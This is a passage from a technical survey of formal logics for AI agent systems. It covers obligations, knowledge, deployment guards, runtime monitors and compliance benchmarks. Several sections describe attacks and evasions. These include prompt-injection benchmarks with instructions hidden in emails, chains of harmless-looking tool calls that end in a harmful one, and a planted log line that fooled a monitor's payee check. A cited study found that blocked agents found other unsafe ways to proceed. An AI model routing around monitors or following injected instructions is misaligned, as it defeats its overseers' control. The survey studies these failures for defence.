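In the last row, neither agent alone guaranteed the bad outcome, but together they did, and either could have prevented it, so the outcome does not show who was at fault. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) gives each agent i its own obligation operator, O_i. The formula O_i φ is true when φ holds in every possible history in which agent i takes one of its allowed actions.

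If the rules let the builder push at any time but require the deployer to wait, O_deployer ¬u is true and O_builder ¬u is false. So only the deployer broke a duty in the last row. It also broke its duty in the second row because it did not see to it that ¬u, even though no harm resulted. The formula for the breach is O_i[i]¬u ∧ ¬[i]¬u, with the deployer as i. If the rules had instead forbidden pushes and let the deployer ship, the builder would have been at fault for the same events in the last row.

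Rong and Ding's histories are like the runs of an interpreted system. Several conditions on the model determine how duties behave:

- Every combination of the agents' available actions is possible.
- Each agent always has at least one allowed action.
- An agent's duties concern only its own actions.
- What an agent ought to do at a given moment does not depend on what anyone does at that moment.

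Together these conditions mean that two agents cannot have opposite duties at the same moment. Suppose the deployer ought to see to it that version 2 is live, and the security agent ought to see to it that it is not. Each has an allowed action, and the two actions can be taken together, so version 2 would be both live and not live. An analyst who wants to model agents with opposed instructions, such as two negotiators, must give them duties to try rather than to succeed.

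The logic also has operators for "at the next step" (X) and "until", which can express deadlines and lasting duties. Rong and Ding give the example of a borrower who must pay interest every year until repaying the loan. A deployer might similarly have to report errors until someone closes the release.

Combining X with possibility gives an approximate account of authority. A reviewer has the power to approve a release if it can act so that, at the next step, the deployer may ship: ◇[reviewer] X P_deployer s, where s is "the deployer ships". The formula is false in one of Sulc's semantic failures, where a reviewer approves a release without the authority to do so. That reviewer can write "approved", but nothing it does changes what the deployer may do. Rong and Ding acknowledge that ◇ expresses physical possibility, not legal power. The formula would therefore also be false for an authorised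 reviewer whose server was down.

Rong and Ding prove that their axioms yield exactly the valid formulas and that the logic is decidable, so an algorithm can determine whether any formula is valid. But their language has no knowledge operator, and a decidability proof does not by itself provide a practical tool. Lawniczak encoded another temporal deontic STIT logic in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. Its automated provers proved most of the axioms and refuted none, but its model finder found no model to confirm that the axioms are consistent. Lawniczak suspects that the logic has only infinite models, which such tools cannot find.

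### Obligations that depend on information

An agent's duties can depend on what it knows, as well as on the facts and the rules. The miners' puzzle, by Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane, is an example. Ten miners are trapped in shaft A or in shaft B, nobody knows which, and floodwater is rising. Rescuers can block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners live; if they block the wrong one, all ten die; and if they block neither, nine live.

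Blocking neither shaft seems right. Yet if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. The mistake is to treat what would be best given the facts as what the rescuers ought to do given their information.

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) introduces Deontic Action Model Logic, which builds this dependence into the definition of obligation. Each world has a number for its desirability. An event model like those for messages describes the agent's options. The value of an option is the average desirability of the worlds the agent would consider possible after taking it. Under a condition φ, the agent ought to take an action if no other option has a higher value and φ is true after the action.

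| Action | Lives saved if the miners are in A | Lives saved if they are in B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers ought to block neither shaft. If someone told them that the miners were in A, blocking A would have a value of 10 and would become obligatory.

The average treats all worlds as equally likely, so the result can depend on how the analyst divides the possibilities into worlds. Suppose the deployer values shipping a working version at 10, shipping a broken one at 0 and waiting at 6. The version works in two of the three worlds w1, w2 and w3, so shipping is worth about 6.7 and the deployer ought to ship. If the analyst records only whether the version works, there are two worlds, so shipping is worth 5 and the deployer ought to wait. Cignarale plans to add probabilities, which would remove this problem.

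One of the logic's axioms also appears to need correcting. It makes an action obligatory under the condition ¬φ whenever the action is possible and is not obligatory under φ. If φ is a contradiction, blocking shaft A is never obligatory under φ, so the axiom makes it obligatory under ¬φ, which is always true. But by the definition, blocking A is not obligatory at all. Also requiring the action to be among the best options would fix this.

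Cignarale also considers when one agent ought to inform another. Alice must treat a patient with one of two drugs. The first almost always works but always fails if the patient has a certain allergy. The second works 40% of the time either way. The patient has the allergy, but only Bethany knows. Given what Alice knows, the drugs are worth 50 and 40, so she ought to give the first, which will fail. If Bethany told her about the allergy, they would be worth 0 and 40, and she ought to give the second.

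In the logic, Bethany ought to tell Alice, on the condition that Alice then knows about the allergy and ought to give the second drug. But under the paper's definitions, speaking and silence both have an average value of 20 for Bethany before Alice chooses a drug, because the calculation does not predict that an uninformed Alice will choose badly. If it predicted Alice's choices, speaking would be worth 40 and silence 0. So a specification for a builder that must report its pushes should include what the deployer will do if it hears nothing.

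### Rules that refer to beliefs

Engesser and Ciabattoni instead keep the rules explicit and let their conditions refer to beliefs. A rule can apply when an agent believes something is true or merely cannot rule it out. In their example, an ambulance approaches a self-driving car from behind, and the car does not know whether there is a cyclist on its right. The car ought to move right for an emergency vehicle, with a penalty of 1 if it doesn't, and must not move right if there is a cyclist, with a penalty of 2 if it does.

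| Decision | Penalty with no cyclist | Penalty with a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that minimises its worst-case penalty stays. If there is no cyclist, it has broken a rule it could have obeyed, although it made the best choice given its beliefs. An auditor with the full log would find a violation, but changing the car's decision procedure would be the wrong repair.

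Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two assessments agree under certain conditions, chiefly that the rules refer to the agent's own beliefs and that those beliefs are accurate. They rewrite the rules as "move right if you believe that an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist" and "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". Staying then breaks no rule under either assessment. When the conditions hold, standard optimisation software can find the best decision.

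The requirement of accurate beliefs excludes agents with false beliefs, which are the ones that most need debugging. Suppose the release rule is "do not ship if you consider it possible that the current version fails". The deployer that assumes nobody has pushed does not consider failure possible, so it obeys the rule even when it ships a broken version in w2. It would break the rule "do not ship unless you know that the current version passes", but Engesser and Ciabattoni's language cannot express that rule directly because it has no knowledge operator.

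Penalties also offer another way to handle Chisholm's puzzle. A deployer that breaks the freeze incurs one penalty if it announces the release and two if it doesn't. The ban stays in force, and a deployer that breaks it still has a reason to announce the release. Somebody must choose the penalty weights, though some researchers instead learn norms from drivers' behaviour.

### Breach, ignorance and the duty to find out

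A deployer that ships a broken version violates the rule "ship only a version that passes", regardless of what it knew. The repair depends on what the deployer knew and whether it had a duty to find out. In the table, t stands for "the deployer requests a new test".

| Failure | Formula | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing breach | s ∧ K ¬p | it reads a report that version 2 failed, and ships it | a gate that blocks the release |
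| Breach in ignorance | s ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬K ¬p | it ships in w2 without having heard of the push | a message or a test result |
| Failure to find out | O t ∧ ¬t | it ships without the test that the rules require | a compulsory test |

An agent that fails to find out can also commit either kind of breach, or neither. In w3 the deployer obeys the rule about broken versions because the version it ships happens to work, but it may still have neglected a duty to test.

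A duty to find out whether the version passes should be written O(K p ∨ K ¬p). As with the duty to inform, O K p would be wrong because it implies O p. Engesser and Ciabattoni's language does not allow duties to believe something, so an analyst using it would instead write a duty to act, such as requesting a test when the deployer cannot rule out a failure.

The AI Act contains duties of both kinds. Lawniczak notes that Article 20 applies to providers that "consider or have reason to consider" that a system breaks the rules, so the duty depends on the provider's view and not only on whether the system breaks them. The words "have reason to" seem to cover a provider that had the evidence but did not draw the conclusion. In awareness logic, such a provider has implicit but not explicit knowledge. Under Article 36, an authority with sufficient reason to suspect an assessment body must investigate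 without delay, and must restrict or withdraw the body's designation if it concludes that the body has failed. An authority that never investigated could not defend its inaction by saying that it had reached no conclusion.

### Deontic policies for AI agents

Most software that controls what AI agents may do only permits or refuses each action. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, built AgenticRei, a prototype that also handles obligations. It works outside the language model, so the model has no part in its decisions. For each tool call or message, it does three things:

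1. It extracts who is acting, what the action is and what it applies to.
2. It looks up the rules and returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny". It denies anything the rules do not explicitly permit, and any action for which the lookup fails.
3. It lets the action proceed or blocks it, and records the decision and the version of the policy in a log.

The policy's author attaches an obligation to a permission by adding a "provision". In one example, an agent may install software on a managed computer but must notify the chief information security officer. When the agent tries to install something, AgenticRei permits the installation and adds the text of the obligation to the result the agent receives. A separate component registers the obligation with a deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it.

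Two further kinds of rule deal with exceptions. A dispensation releases an agent from an obligation. For example, a payments agent must report certain large transactions to the US authorities within 15 days, but not if the other party is legally exempt. A priority rule determines which of two conflicting rules prevails. For example, an organisation might forbid all exports of regulated data but give priority to a rule that permits them for agents with a credential from its compliance authority. AgenticRei needs someone to write the priority down, whereas Parent's logic derives it from the content of the rules. Writing it down takes more work but leaves a record of who made the exception.

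The prototype implements permissions, prohibitions, obligations, dispensations and priorities. It only simulates credential checks, by matching the issuer's name against a list. Joshi and colleagues were still connecting it to the software that runs real agents. In preliminary measurements on one computer, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, including less than one for the rule lookup. The researchers did not measure how often agents fulfil their obligations or how often people write the policies correctly. The system also does not check for conflicts before deployment, so it would not warn an author whose rules leave an agent with no acceptable action.

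AgenticRei can block a forbidden action, but it can't make an agent perform a required one. The agent learns of its duty to notify after the installation has gone ahead, and whether it complies depends partly on how the model interprets "must". When notification matters more than speed, a safer design would permit the installation only after the agent has sent the notification.

A provision also takes effect only when AgenticRei grants the permission. If an agent installs software by a route that the system does not intercept, no permission is granted, so no duty to notify arises, although that is when the security officer most needs to hear about it. Under Rule 3 in Chisholm's puzzle, by contrast, the duty to announce follows from the deployment itself, with or without permission. Policy authors who want such duties must write them as separate obligations, and something other than the gate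 has to detect the triggering action.

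## Checking a specification against a system or its logs

A release rule such as "ship only if K p", where p is "the current version passes its tests" and K p means that the agent knows p, is useful only if someone can check it. Model checking tests a formula against every run that a design allows. Monitoring tests it against the events of one run, in a stored log or while the system is working. Whether an agent knew p depends partly on runs that did not happen. A model checker covers those runs and can evaluate K p directly, but a monitor has to use a substitute that it can compute from recorded events.

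### Model checking a design

A model checker evaluates a formula from the inside out, computing for each part the set of states where that part is true. For K φ, it groups the states that the agent cannot tell apart and keeps the groups in which φ is true throughout. In the deployment example, K_builder ¬K_deployer p takes four steps:

1. p is true in w1 and w3.
2. The deployer cannot tell the three worlds apart and p is false in w2, so K_deployer p is true nowhere.
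3. ¬K_deployer p is therefore true in all three worlds.
4. The builder's groups are {w1} and {w2, w3}. The formula from step 3 is true throughout both, so the whole formula is true everywhere.

The builder always knows that the deployer lacks the information, so it can't excuse its silence by saying that it thought the deployer knew.

For a whole design, the release rule becomes AG(s → K_deployer p), where s is "the deployer ships" and AG means "at every point of every run". *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2007) describes two tools that check such formulas. MCK was the first available checker to combine time and knowledge, and MCMAS also supports obligations.

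The user still has to choose how to define each agent's local state. According to *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013), MCK supports three choices and MCMAS supports only the observational one. The choice changes the result for the deployer, which reads "tests passed" at time 1, before any push is possible, and ships at time 3.

| Choice | Deployer's local state | Does it know p at time 1? | At time 3? |
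|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | what it observes now | no | no |
| Clock | what it observes now, and the time | yes | no |
| Perfect recall | everything it has observed so far | yes | no |

*Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) defines perfect recall as the full history of the values an agent could observe. The agents move in step, so an agent can also tell the time from the length of its history. Perfect recall is the right choice for checking whether the system ever gave an agent enough information. If software trims a language model's context window, the observational choice is closer to what the model can use.

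SMCDEL, a checker for dynamic epistemic logic, avoids listing the worlds. It describes them with a Boolean formula and lists the propositions each agent observes. In the deployment example the formula is q ∨ p, where q is "the builder has pushed version 2". This excludes only the case with no push and a failing version. The builder observes q and the deployer observes neither proposition. K φ then means that φ is true for all values of the unobserved propositions that fit the formula. For K_builder p, only p varies:

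((q ∨ true) → true) ∧ ((q ∨ false) → false), which simplifies to ¬q.

So the builder knows p exactly when it has not pushed. Both p and q vary across the states the deployer considers possible. One of those states has q true and p false, so K_deployer p is false in every state.

Checking a knowledge formula takes polynomial time in the size of an explicit Kripke model. But Behnke and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of a compact symbolic description, even without announcements or other events. A description with n propositions can represent 2ⁿ worlds, and the checker may have to go through all of them. The symbolic method still outperforms explicit models in benchmarks.

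The number of states grows quickly as agents are added. Three agents with ten yes-or-no variables each have 2³⁰ combined states, about a billion, and a fourth agent raises this to about a trillion. Regular structure can make it possible to check even larger models. Lomuscio and Penczek report checking a model of the dining cryptographers protocol with about 10³⁶ states. The protocol lets a group find out whether one of its members paid the bill without revealing who.

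Language models are far beyond this range, since a context window of only 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. An analyst must reduce the context to a few facts, such as which reports the agent has read, and let the modelled agent take any action its tools allow. The modelled system then has more runs than the real one. This is safe for checking the release rule, because extra runs can only remove knowledge of p. If the deployer knows p in the model, it also knows p in reality. The extra runs make the model unsafe for checking secrecy, because an agent that cannot work out a secret in the model may be able to in the real system, where fewer runs are possible.

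Model checking can also find agents that wait too long to decide. In *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025) used MCK on protocols in which agents must agree on a value although some may crash or fail to send messages. They checked whether agents decide as soon as they have the necessary knowledge, and found published protocols in which agents could decide earlier with the same messages. They also used MCK to generate the optimal protocols automatically, and concluded that the method is feasible for small models.

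### Rules about the past

A monitor has only one run, so most monitoring rules refer to recorded events. Three past-time operators are enough for many of them:

- Y φ ("previously"): φ was true at the previous event.
- ◆φ ("once"): φ is true now or was true at some earlier event.
- φ S ψ ("since"): ψ was true at some event, and φ has been true at every event after it, up to now.

The rule "every deployment follows a passed test of that same version" is

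G ∀v (deploy(v) → ◆pass(v)).

The variable v in the rule above means that the version deployed must be the one that passed. Suppose the log contains pass(1), push(2) and deploy(2). The rule flags this log because version 2 has no recorded pass, whereas a rule that required only some earlier pass would accept it because version 1 passed. The rule above applies whether or not version 2 works, so it also flags the lucky release in w3.

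If a later failure should cancel a pass, ◆pass(v) becomes ¬fail(v) S pass(v). This formula is true now if the version has just passed, or if it has not just failed and the formula was true at the previous event. A monitor can therefore evaluate it by storing one bit per version, without rereading the log.

A monitor can also check rules about the past before an action happens and block the action if it would break one. A rule such as G(search → F cite), which requires a citation after every search, cannot fail until the run ends, because the citation could still come. Elkoussy and Perez therefore check such rules only on the finished trace.

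### Causal Past Logic

When several agents write to one log, an agent may make a decision without knowing about an event that appears earlier in the log. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) handles this by evaluating rules only over events that could have influenced the decision. An event could have influenced the decision if it was one of the agent's own events up to that point, or if a chain of messages from it had reached the agent by then.

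The logic adds the operator @a(φ), which means φ is true at agent a's latest visible event. If no event of a is visible, @a(φ) is false. The term @a.x is the value of variable x at that latest event. Y and S follow the history of a single agent, so @tester(◆pass) means that the tester has recorded a pass, as far as the deciding agent can see.

In the following run, the builder's notice is still on its way when the deployer decides. The last column lists the latest events of the tester, the builder and the deployer, in that order, that the agent in that row can see.

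| Log order | Event | Latest visible events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1: the tester records a pass for version 1 | T1, none, none |
| 2 | T2: the tester sends its report to the deployer | T2, none, none |
| 3 | D1: the deployer receives the report | T2, none, D1 |
| 4 | B1: the builder pushes version 2 | none, B1, none |
| 5 | B2: the builder sends a push notice to the deployer | none, B2, none |
| 6 | D2: the deployer decides whether to ship | T2, none, D2 |
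| 7 | D3: the deployer receives the notice | T2, B2, D3 |

Suppose the deployer may ship under the guard

@tester(◆pass) ∧ ¬@builder(◆push).

At D2 the deployer can see the tester's pass but no builder event, so the guard is true and the deployer ships. At D3 the builder's push has become visible and the guard is false. The last column shows that the deployer could not have known about the push when it shipped. Someone reading the merged log might otherwise conclude that the deployer ignored the push, which appears two lines above the decision to ship. The deployer followed its guard correctly, so the repair is to change how the builder and the deployer coordinate.

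In Bollig's own example, a code review, an agent may merge a change if the latest visible test record concerns the proposed version and contains a pass with no later failure. This guard, too, permits a merge when a test has failed but the report of the failure has not yet reached the agent.

To evaluate guards during a run, each agent stores a count of every agent's visible events and the truth value of each part of each guard at the latest of those events. Every message carries a copy of this data. The recipient compares counts and keeps the more recent entry for each agent, so a message that arrives late cannot overwrite newer information.

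Bollig proves that this method is correct. Immediately after an agent's monitor processes an event, it evaluates a guard as true exactly when the guard is true at that event under the logic's definition. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem. The theorem assumes that every message carries the monitor's data and that the recorded values are accurate, so it doesn't apply if a tester records a pass without running the tests.

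The guards add modest overhead. In Bollig's measurements, the code-review guard took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. Message data grew to 17 kilobytes in a test with 32 agents. Bollig also asked a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra to write workflows with guards for two short specifications, three times each. All six final versions were correct. In one run, the coding agent first applied "since" to the wrong agent's history, then found the mistake with its own tests.

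### Visibility and knowledge

Visible events give an agent, or at least its monitor, a kind of knowledge. If the monitor's data includes a pass, the pass happened in every run where the monitor has that data. Nested operators work the same way. At the deployer, @reviewer(@tester(◆pass)) means that the reviewer's latest visible event already had the tester's pass in its past. The deployer needs this chain of messages, from the tester through the reviewer to itself, to know that the reviewer knew of the pass.

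Not seeing an event is not enough to know that it didn't happen. At D2 no push is visible to the deployer, but its data would be the same whether or not the builder had pushed, so K ¬q is false even though ¬@builder(◆push) is true. A safer guard would require positive evidence, such as a visible confirmation that the builder has frozen the repository until the release is over.

An agent can also know things that Causal Past Logic leaves out. The deployer can sometimes infer that no push has happened because it has heard nothing, or because the system blocks pushes after a test. Both inferences depend on which runs are possible, but a guard over visible events is evaluated only on the current run.

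The logic can also attribute more knowledge to a language model than it has. In one of Bollig's test workflows, a guard read the result of a coin toss recorded three agents away, although the messages contained only a meaningless token. The monitor had access to the result, but it was not in the model's context window.

### Measuring compliance with AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez measured how well individual language-model agents follow temporal rules. Their system, AgentLTL, gives each rule a weight and scores a trace as 1 minus the violated rules' share of the total weight. Seven models carried out 12 kinds of procedure using simple arithmetic tools, with 360 runs per model in each setting.

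In one setting the agents worked unaided. In another, the monitor blocked any call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the same call through if the agent repeated it. The strictest setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Unaided | Warn, then allow | Block and end run | Correct answers, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 33% |
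| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 51% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 94% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 83% |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models. Ending the run reduced compliance for three, because the agents could no longer recover from their mistakes. Correct answers did not reliably indicate compliance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right 94% of the time but often broke the procedure, and Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedure fairly well but was usually wrong.

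A second experiment tested more directly what agents know. Three models had to say where functions and classes were defined in 16 code repositories, and a rule required every name, path and number in an answer to appear in some tool result. With the default prompt, the two larger models gave correct but unsupported answers in about half of their traces, and almost never gave correct and supported ones. If the local state is the context window, these models did not know the answers they gave. They had recalled or guessed them, which works only while the repository matches the model's memory. An agent can satisfy the rule by declining to answer. A language-model judge accepted 6.4% of answers as supported, compared with 20.9% under the rule.

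AgentLTL can also be used to train models. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model with a reward based half on its compliance score and half on correct answers and similarity to a reference solution. The model's compliance on the full benchmark rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its accuracy rose from 13% to 57%. AgentLTL cannot replace a guard like the deployer's because its rules do not yet cover coordination between agents.

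### What the log has to record

Unlike synthetic tasks, logs from other sources often don't record everything the rules need. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested temporal rules by replaying other researchers' published logs through MonPoly, an existing monitor, without running any agents. The logs came from AgentDojo, which contains attacks that place instructions to the agent inside an email or document, and STAC, which contains 483 chains of harmless-looking tool calls that end in a harmful one.

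They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action. The rule for destructive actions is G ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a)). They also tried a more specific rule for bank transfers, which flags a payment only if the payee does not appear in earlier account records.

| Rules and data | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five general rules, STAC | 71.8% | none in the data |
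| Five general rules, AgentDojo | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Approval before transfers, AgentDojo banking | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Known payee, AgentDojo banking | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The AgentDojo figures are for successful attacks on GPT-4o, an older model. The 29.3% rate is based on only 123 harmless runs, so its 95% interval is wide, from 22% to 38%. Even 22% is too high for automatic blocking, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the general rules only to select runs for human review.

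The detection rates are also little evidence about temporal logic. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so ◆approved(a) is always false and the rule flags every risky action. A list of forbidden keywords would have flagged the same actions. The payee rule does depend on the history, and it nearly halved the false alarms in banking but lost about a tenth of the detections.

In AgentDojo the user speaks only once, at the start, and cannot approve anything later, so better log parsing would not recover the missing approvals. Kekatos and colleagues compared this with τ-bench, where the agent's instructions require it to ask customers before changing their records. Permission precedes the change in 52.5% of 1,980 τ-bench runs, compared with 0.6% of the STAC chains. An approval rule therefore needs a workflow in which someone can approve, as well as a log field to record the approval.

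The log must also be trustworthy. Planting one line that looked like an account record made the payee rule accept the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. The same attack never worked against a revised rule that accepts a payee only from the reply to a lookup the agent actually made. On logs without this attack, both versions of the rule gave the same detections and false alarms, so a test without an adversary would not have revealed the weakness.

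*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives the general condition behind these results. A monitor can answer a question exactly only if any two histories that produce the same observations require the same answer. This has the same form as the definition of knowledge, with the monitor's observations as its local state. On AgentDojo, an approved and an unapproved transfer would leave the same record, so no monitor could tell them apart.

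Ferrando demonstrated the condition with constructed tests of an incident-response workflow in which an agent may send a report only after approval for that incident. With full observations, the monitors blocked all six unsafe requests and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers, they allowed a report on incident B after an approval for incident A. When the monitors received only the reporting events, they had no record of any approval and blocked both safe requests.

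In the deployment example, every test, push and release event in the log needs to include the version number. The log also needs to record when each message was sent and received, so that we can reconstruct what the deployer could have known. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event, including the time, the source of the data, an approval identifier and the state before and after the action.

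Monitors do better with more information. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which also used replayed AgentDojo runs but had a list of the legitimate targets for each task. In practice, someone would have to supply that list. With ContrAgent, the success rate of the benchmark's main attack on GPT-4o fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. The choice of rules also affected detection on R-Judge, a set of labelled agent records. The five general rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records, while contracts based on the benchmark's own list of risks flagged 87%.

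Replays cannot show what an agent does after a monitor blocks it. Xiao and colleagues also tested ContrAgent live on customer-service procedures. It raised correct refusals of forbidden requests from 32% to 98% and barely changed the completion rate for permitted ones. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment with a much worse outcome. The monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents then found other unsafe ways to proceed. In most settings, they finished fewer than 5% of their tasks correctly without breaking a safety rule. That result comes from one study, but it is a reason to measure completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

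### Guards that test knowledge

The monitors above check recorded events, and deontic policy engines check permissions. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guard that checks what agents know. A language model proposes an action with a precondition, such as "agent a does not yet know b's secret". The guard evaluates the precondition against an exact symbolic record of the agents' information, which the language model cannot edit. It permits the action only if the precondition is true, and otherwise returns the condition that failed.

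Their formal model covers "gossip", in which each agent starts with one secret and two agents in a call exchange all their secrets. With the precondition above, the guard permits a first call between a and b but denies a second, because by then a knows b's secret.

The model also assigns a positive weight to each history an agent considers possible, representing how likely the agent thinks that history is. An agent knows φ when the probability of φ is 1. Nasiri and colleagues prove that changing the weights never changes the guard's knowledge-based decisions, as long as all weights remain positive and the possible histories stay the same. This is because the probability of φ is 1 if φ is true in every possible history, and below 1 otherwise, since any history where φ is false has positive weight.

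Suppose the deployer gives w1 a weight of 98 and w2 and w3 a weight of 1 each. The probability of p is then 99%, but K p is false because p is false in w2. If the deployer's confidence in w1 grows until the probability of p is 99.99%, K p is still false and the guard still refuses. Only information that rules out w2 will change the decision, so a model's confidence can't make up for a missing test. But the guard also can't express a rule that tolerates some risk, such as "ship if the version is at least 99% likely to work".

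Nasiri and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always evaluate the guard, but their proof covers only a restricted form of gossip and preconditions without nested knowledge. It does not cover the deployer's knowledge of what the reviewer knows. It also does not cover ordinary messages and tool calls, including the deployer's act of shipping, for which the model has no formal rules yet. They did not test an implementation.

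With existing tools, a developer could instead test knowledge at design time by writing a simple guard g over visible events and using a model checker to test whether AG(g → K_deployer p) is true. For the guard in the seven-event run, the formula is false, and the checker could return the run in which the push notice is still in transit. If g also requires a visible confirmation of a freeze, and the design keeps the freeze in place until the release is over, the formula is true. The deployer's software then only has to evaluate g. This guarantee covers only the ways of pushing that the model includes, so a builder with an emergency route around the freeze that the model omits could still cause the deployer to ship an untested version.

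## Learning the accessibility relation from behaviour

A model checker can evaluate K_deployer p only if someone has specified which worlds the deployer cannot tell apart. When a log records every message an agent has read, an analyst can work out that relation from the log. But a robot's documentation may omit which shelves its camera covers, drivers may follow a norm that nobody has written down, and a transcript may leave out who was present at an event. In these cases, the only evidence about the relation is what the agents report and do.

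*Modal Logic Neural Networks* (Sulc and Naddour, 2025) shows how a program can learn the accessibility relation from such evidence. A model checker starts with a relation and computes which formulas are true. In this method, the analyst instead asserts formulas that should be true, such as "robot 2 knows that shelf 3 is empty", and the program adjusts the relation until they are. It does this by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which repeatedly changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces an error. Truth and accessibility therefore have to be numbers that can change slightly, rather than yes or no.

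### Truth values between 0 and 1

In a modal logic neural network, every proposition has a truth value between 0 and 1 in each world. The connectives follow the rules of Łukasiewicz's many-valued logic.

| Formula | Value | If a = 0.9 and b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ¬a | 1 − a | 0.1 |
| a ∧ b | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.5 |
| a ∨ b | min(1, a + b) | 1 |
| a → b | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.7 |

When a and b are 0 or 1, these rules give the ordinary truth tables. An implication is fully true whenever b is at least as true as a.

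The accessibility relation becomes a matrix A, in which the entry A[w, w′] is the degree to which w′ is accessible from w. The formula □φ is true at w when "if w′ is accessible, then φ is true at w′" holds for every world w′. Taking the lowest value of that implication gives the box, and the diamond is its mirror image:

□φ(w) = the minimum over all w′ of min(1, 1 − A[w, w′] + φ(w′))

◇φ(w) = the maximum over all w′ of max(0, A[w, w′] + φ(w′) − 1)

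If A[w, w′] is 0, the term for w′ in the first formula is 1, so an inaccessible world cannot lower the value of the box. When all the numbers are 0 or 1, both formulas reduce to the standard definitions.

An exact minimum depends only on its smallest term, so gradient descent would correct one entry at a time and ignore the rest. Sulc and Naddour replace it with a soft minimum, to which every term contributes:

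smin(x₁, …, xₙ) = −τ log(e^(−x₁/τ) + … + e^(−xₙ/τ))

The number τ, called the temperature, controls how much the larger terms matter. The error this introduces has a simple bound:

1. Let m be the smallest of the n terms. The largest number in the sum is then e^(−m/τ), so the sum lies between e^(−m/τ) and n times that.
2. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −τ reverses the inequalities, which gives m − τ log n ≤ smin ≤ m.

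The soft minimum therefore never overstates how true □φ is, and understates it by at most τ log n. At a temperature of 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for three worlds and 0.42 for 70. For 20,000 worlds it can reach 0.99, which makes the result useless. To keep the error below ε, τ must be at most ε/log n, so larger models need lower temperatures. Alternatively, including only the eight most accessible worlds in each row limits the error from the soft minimum to 0.21 at a temperature of 0.1.

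Because the soft minimum may be too low, the program also computes an upper estimate, a weighted average of the terms that gives most weight to the smallest. An average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so the exact minimum lies between the two estimates. The value of each box formula is therefore an interval [L, U].

The contradiction loss measures how far the asserted formulas are from true. Asserting that a formula is true adds 1 − U to the loss, and asserting that it is false adds L. When φ and ψ have single truth values instead of intervals, the implication φ → ψ adds φ − ψ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss also includes L − U when the lower end of an interval exceeds the upper end, which can happen when the evidence for and against a statement comes as two separate scores. Training changes the entries of A to reduce the total loss, without anyone having to label the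 entries as right or wrong.

### A traffic rule

Sulc works through a small example in which "accessible" means "permitted as the next situation". A car is waiting at a red light (world a). It can keep waiting, drive off once the light is green (b) or drive through on red (c). The rule is □(red → ¬move).

| World | red | move | red → ¬move | Access from a | Term in the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
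| a: waits at red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 − 1.0 + 1 = 1 |
| b: drives off on green | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 − 0.9 + 1 = 1.1, capped at 1 |
| c: drives through on red | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.4 |

The smallest term is 0.4, so the rule holds at a only to degree 0.40, and asserting it gives a loss of 0.60. Training then lowers the third entry, A[a, c], from 0.6 to about 0.03. This raises the rule's degree to 0.97, and driving off on green is still permitted to degree 0.90. Training stops just before the entry reaches 0 because the loss uses the upper estimate U, which reaches 1 before the exact value does.

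Sulc's code for this example lets only A[a, c] change, but training would have changed mainly that entry anyway. Sulc and Naddour show that the gradient of the soft minimum with respect to each entry is proportional to the corresponding world's share of the sum of exponentials, and here c accounts for 99.7% of the sum. A world has a large share only if it is accessible and violates the rule, so training mostly changes the entries for such worlds.

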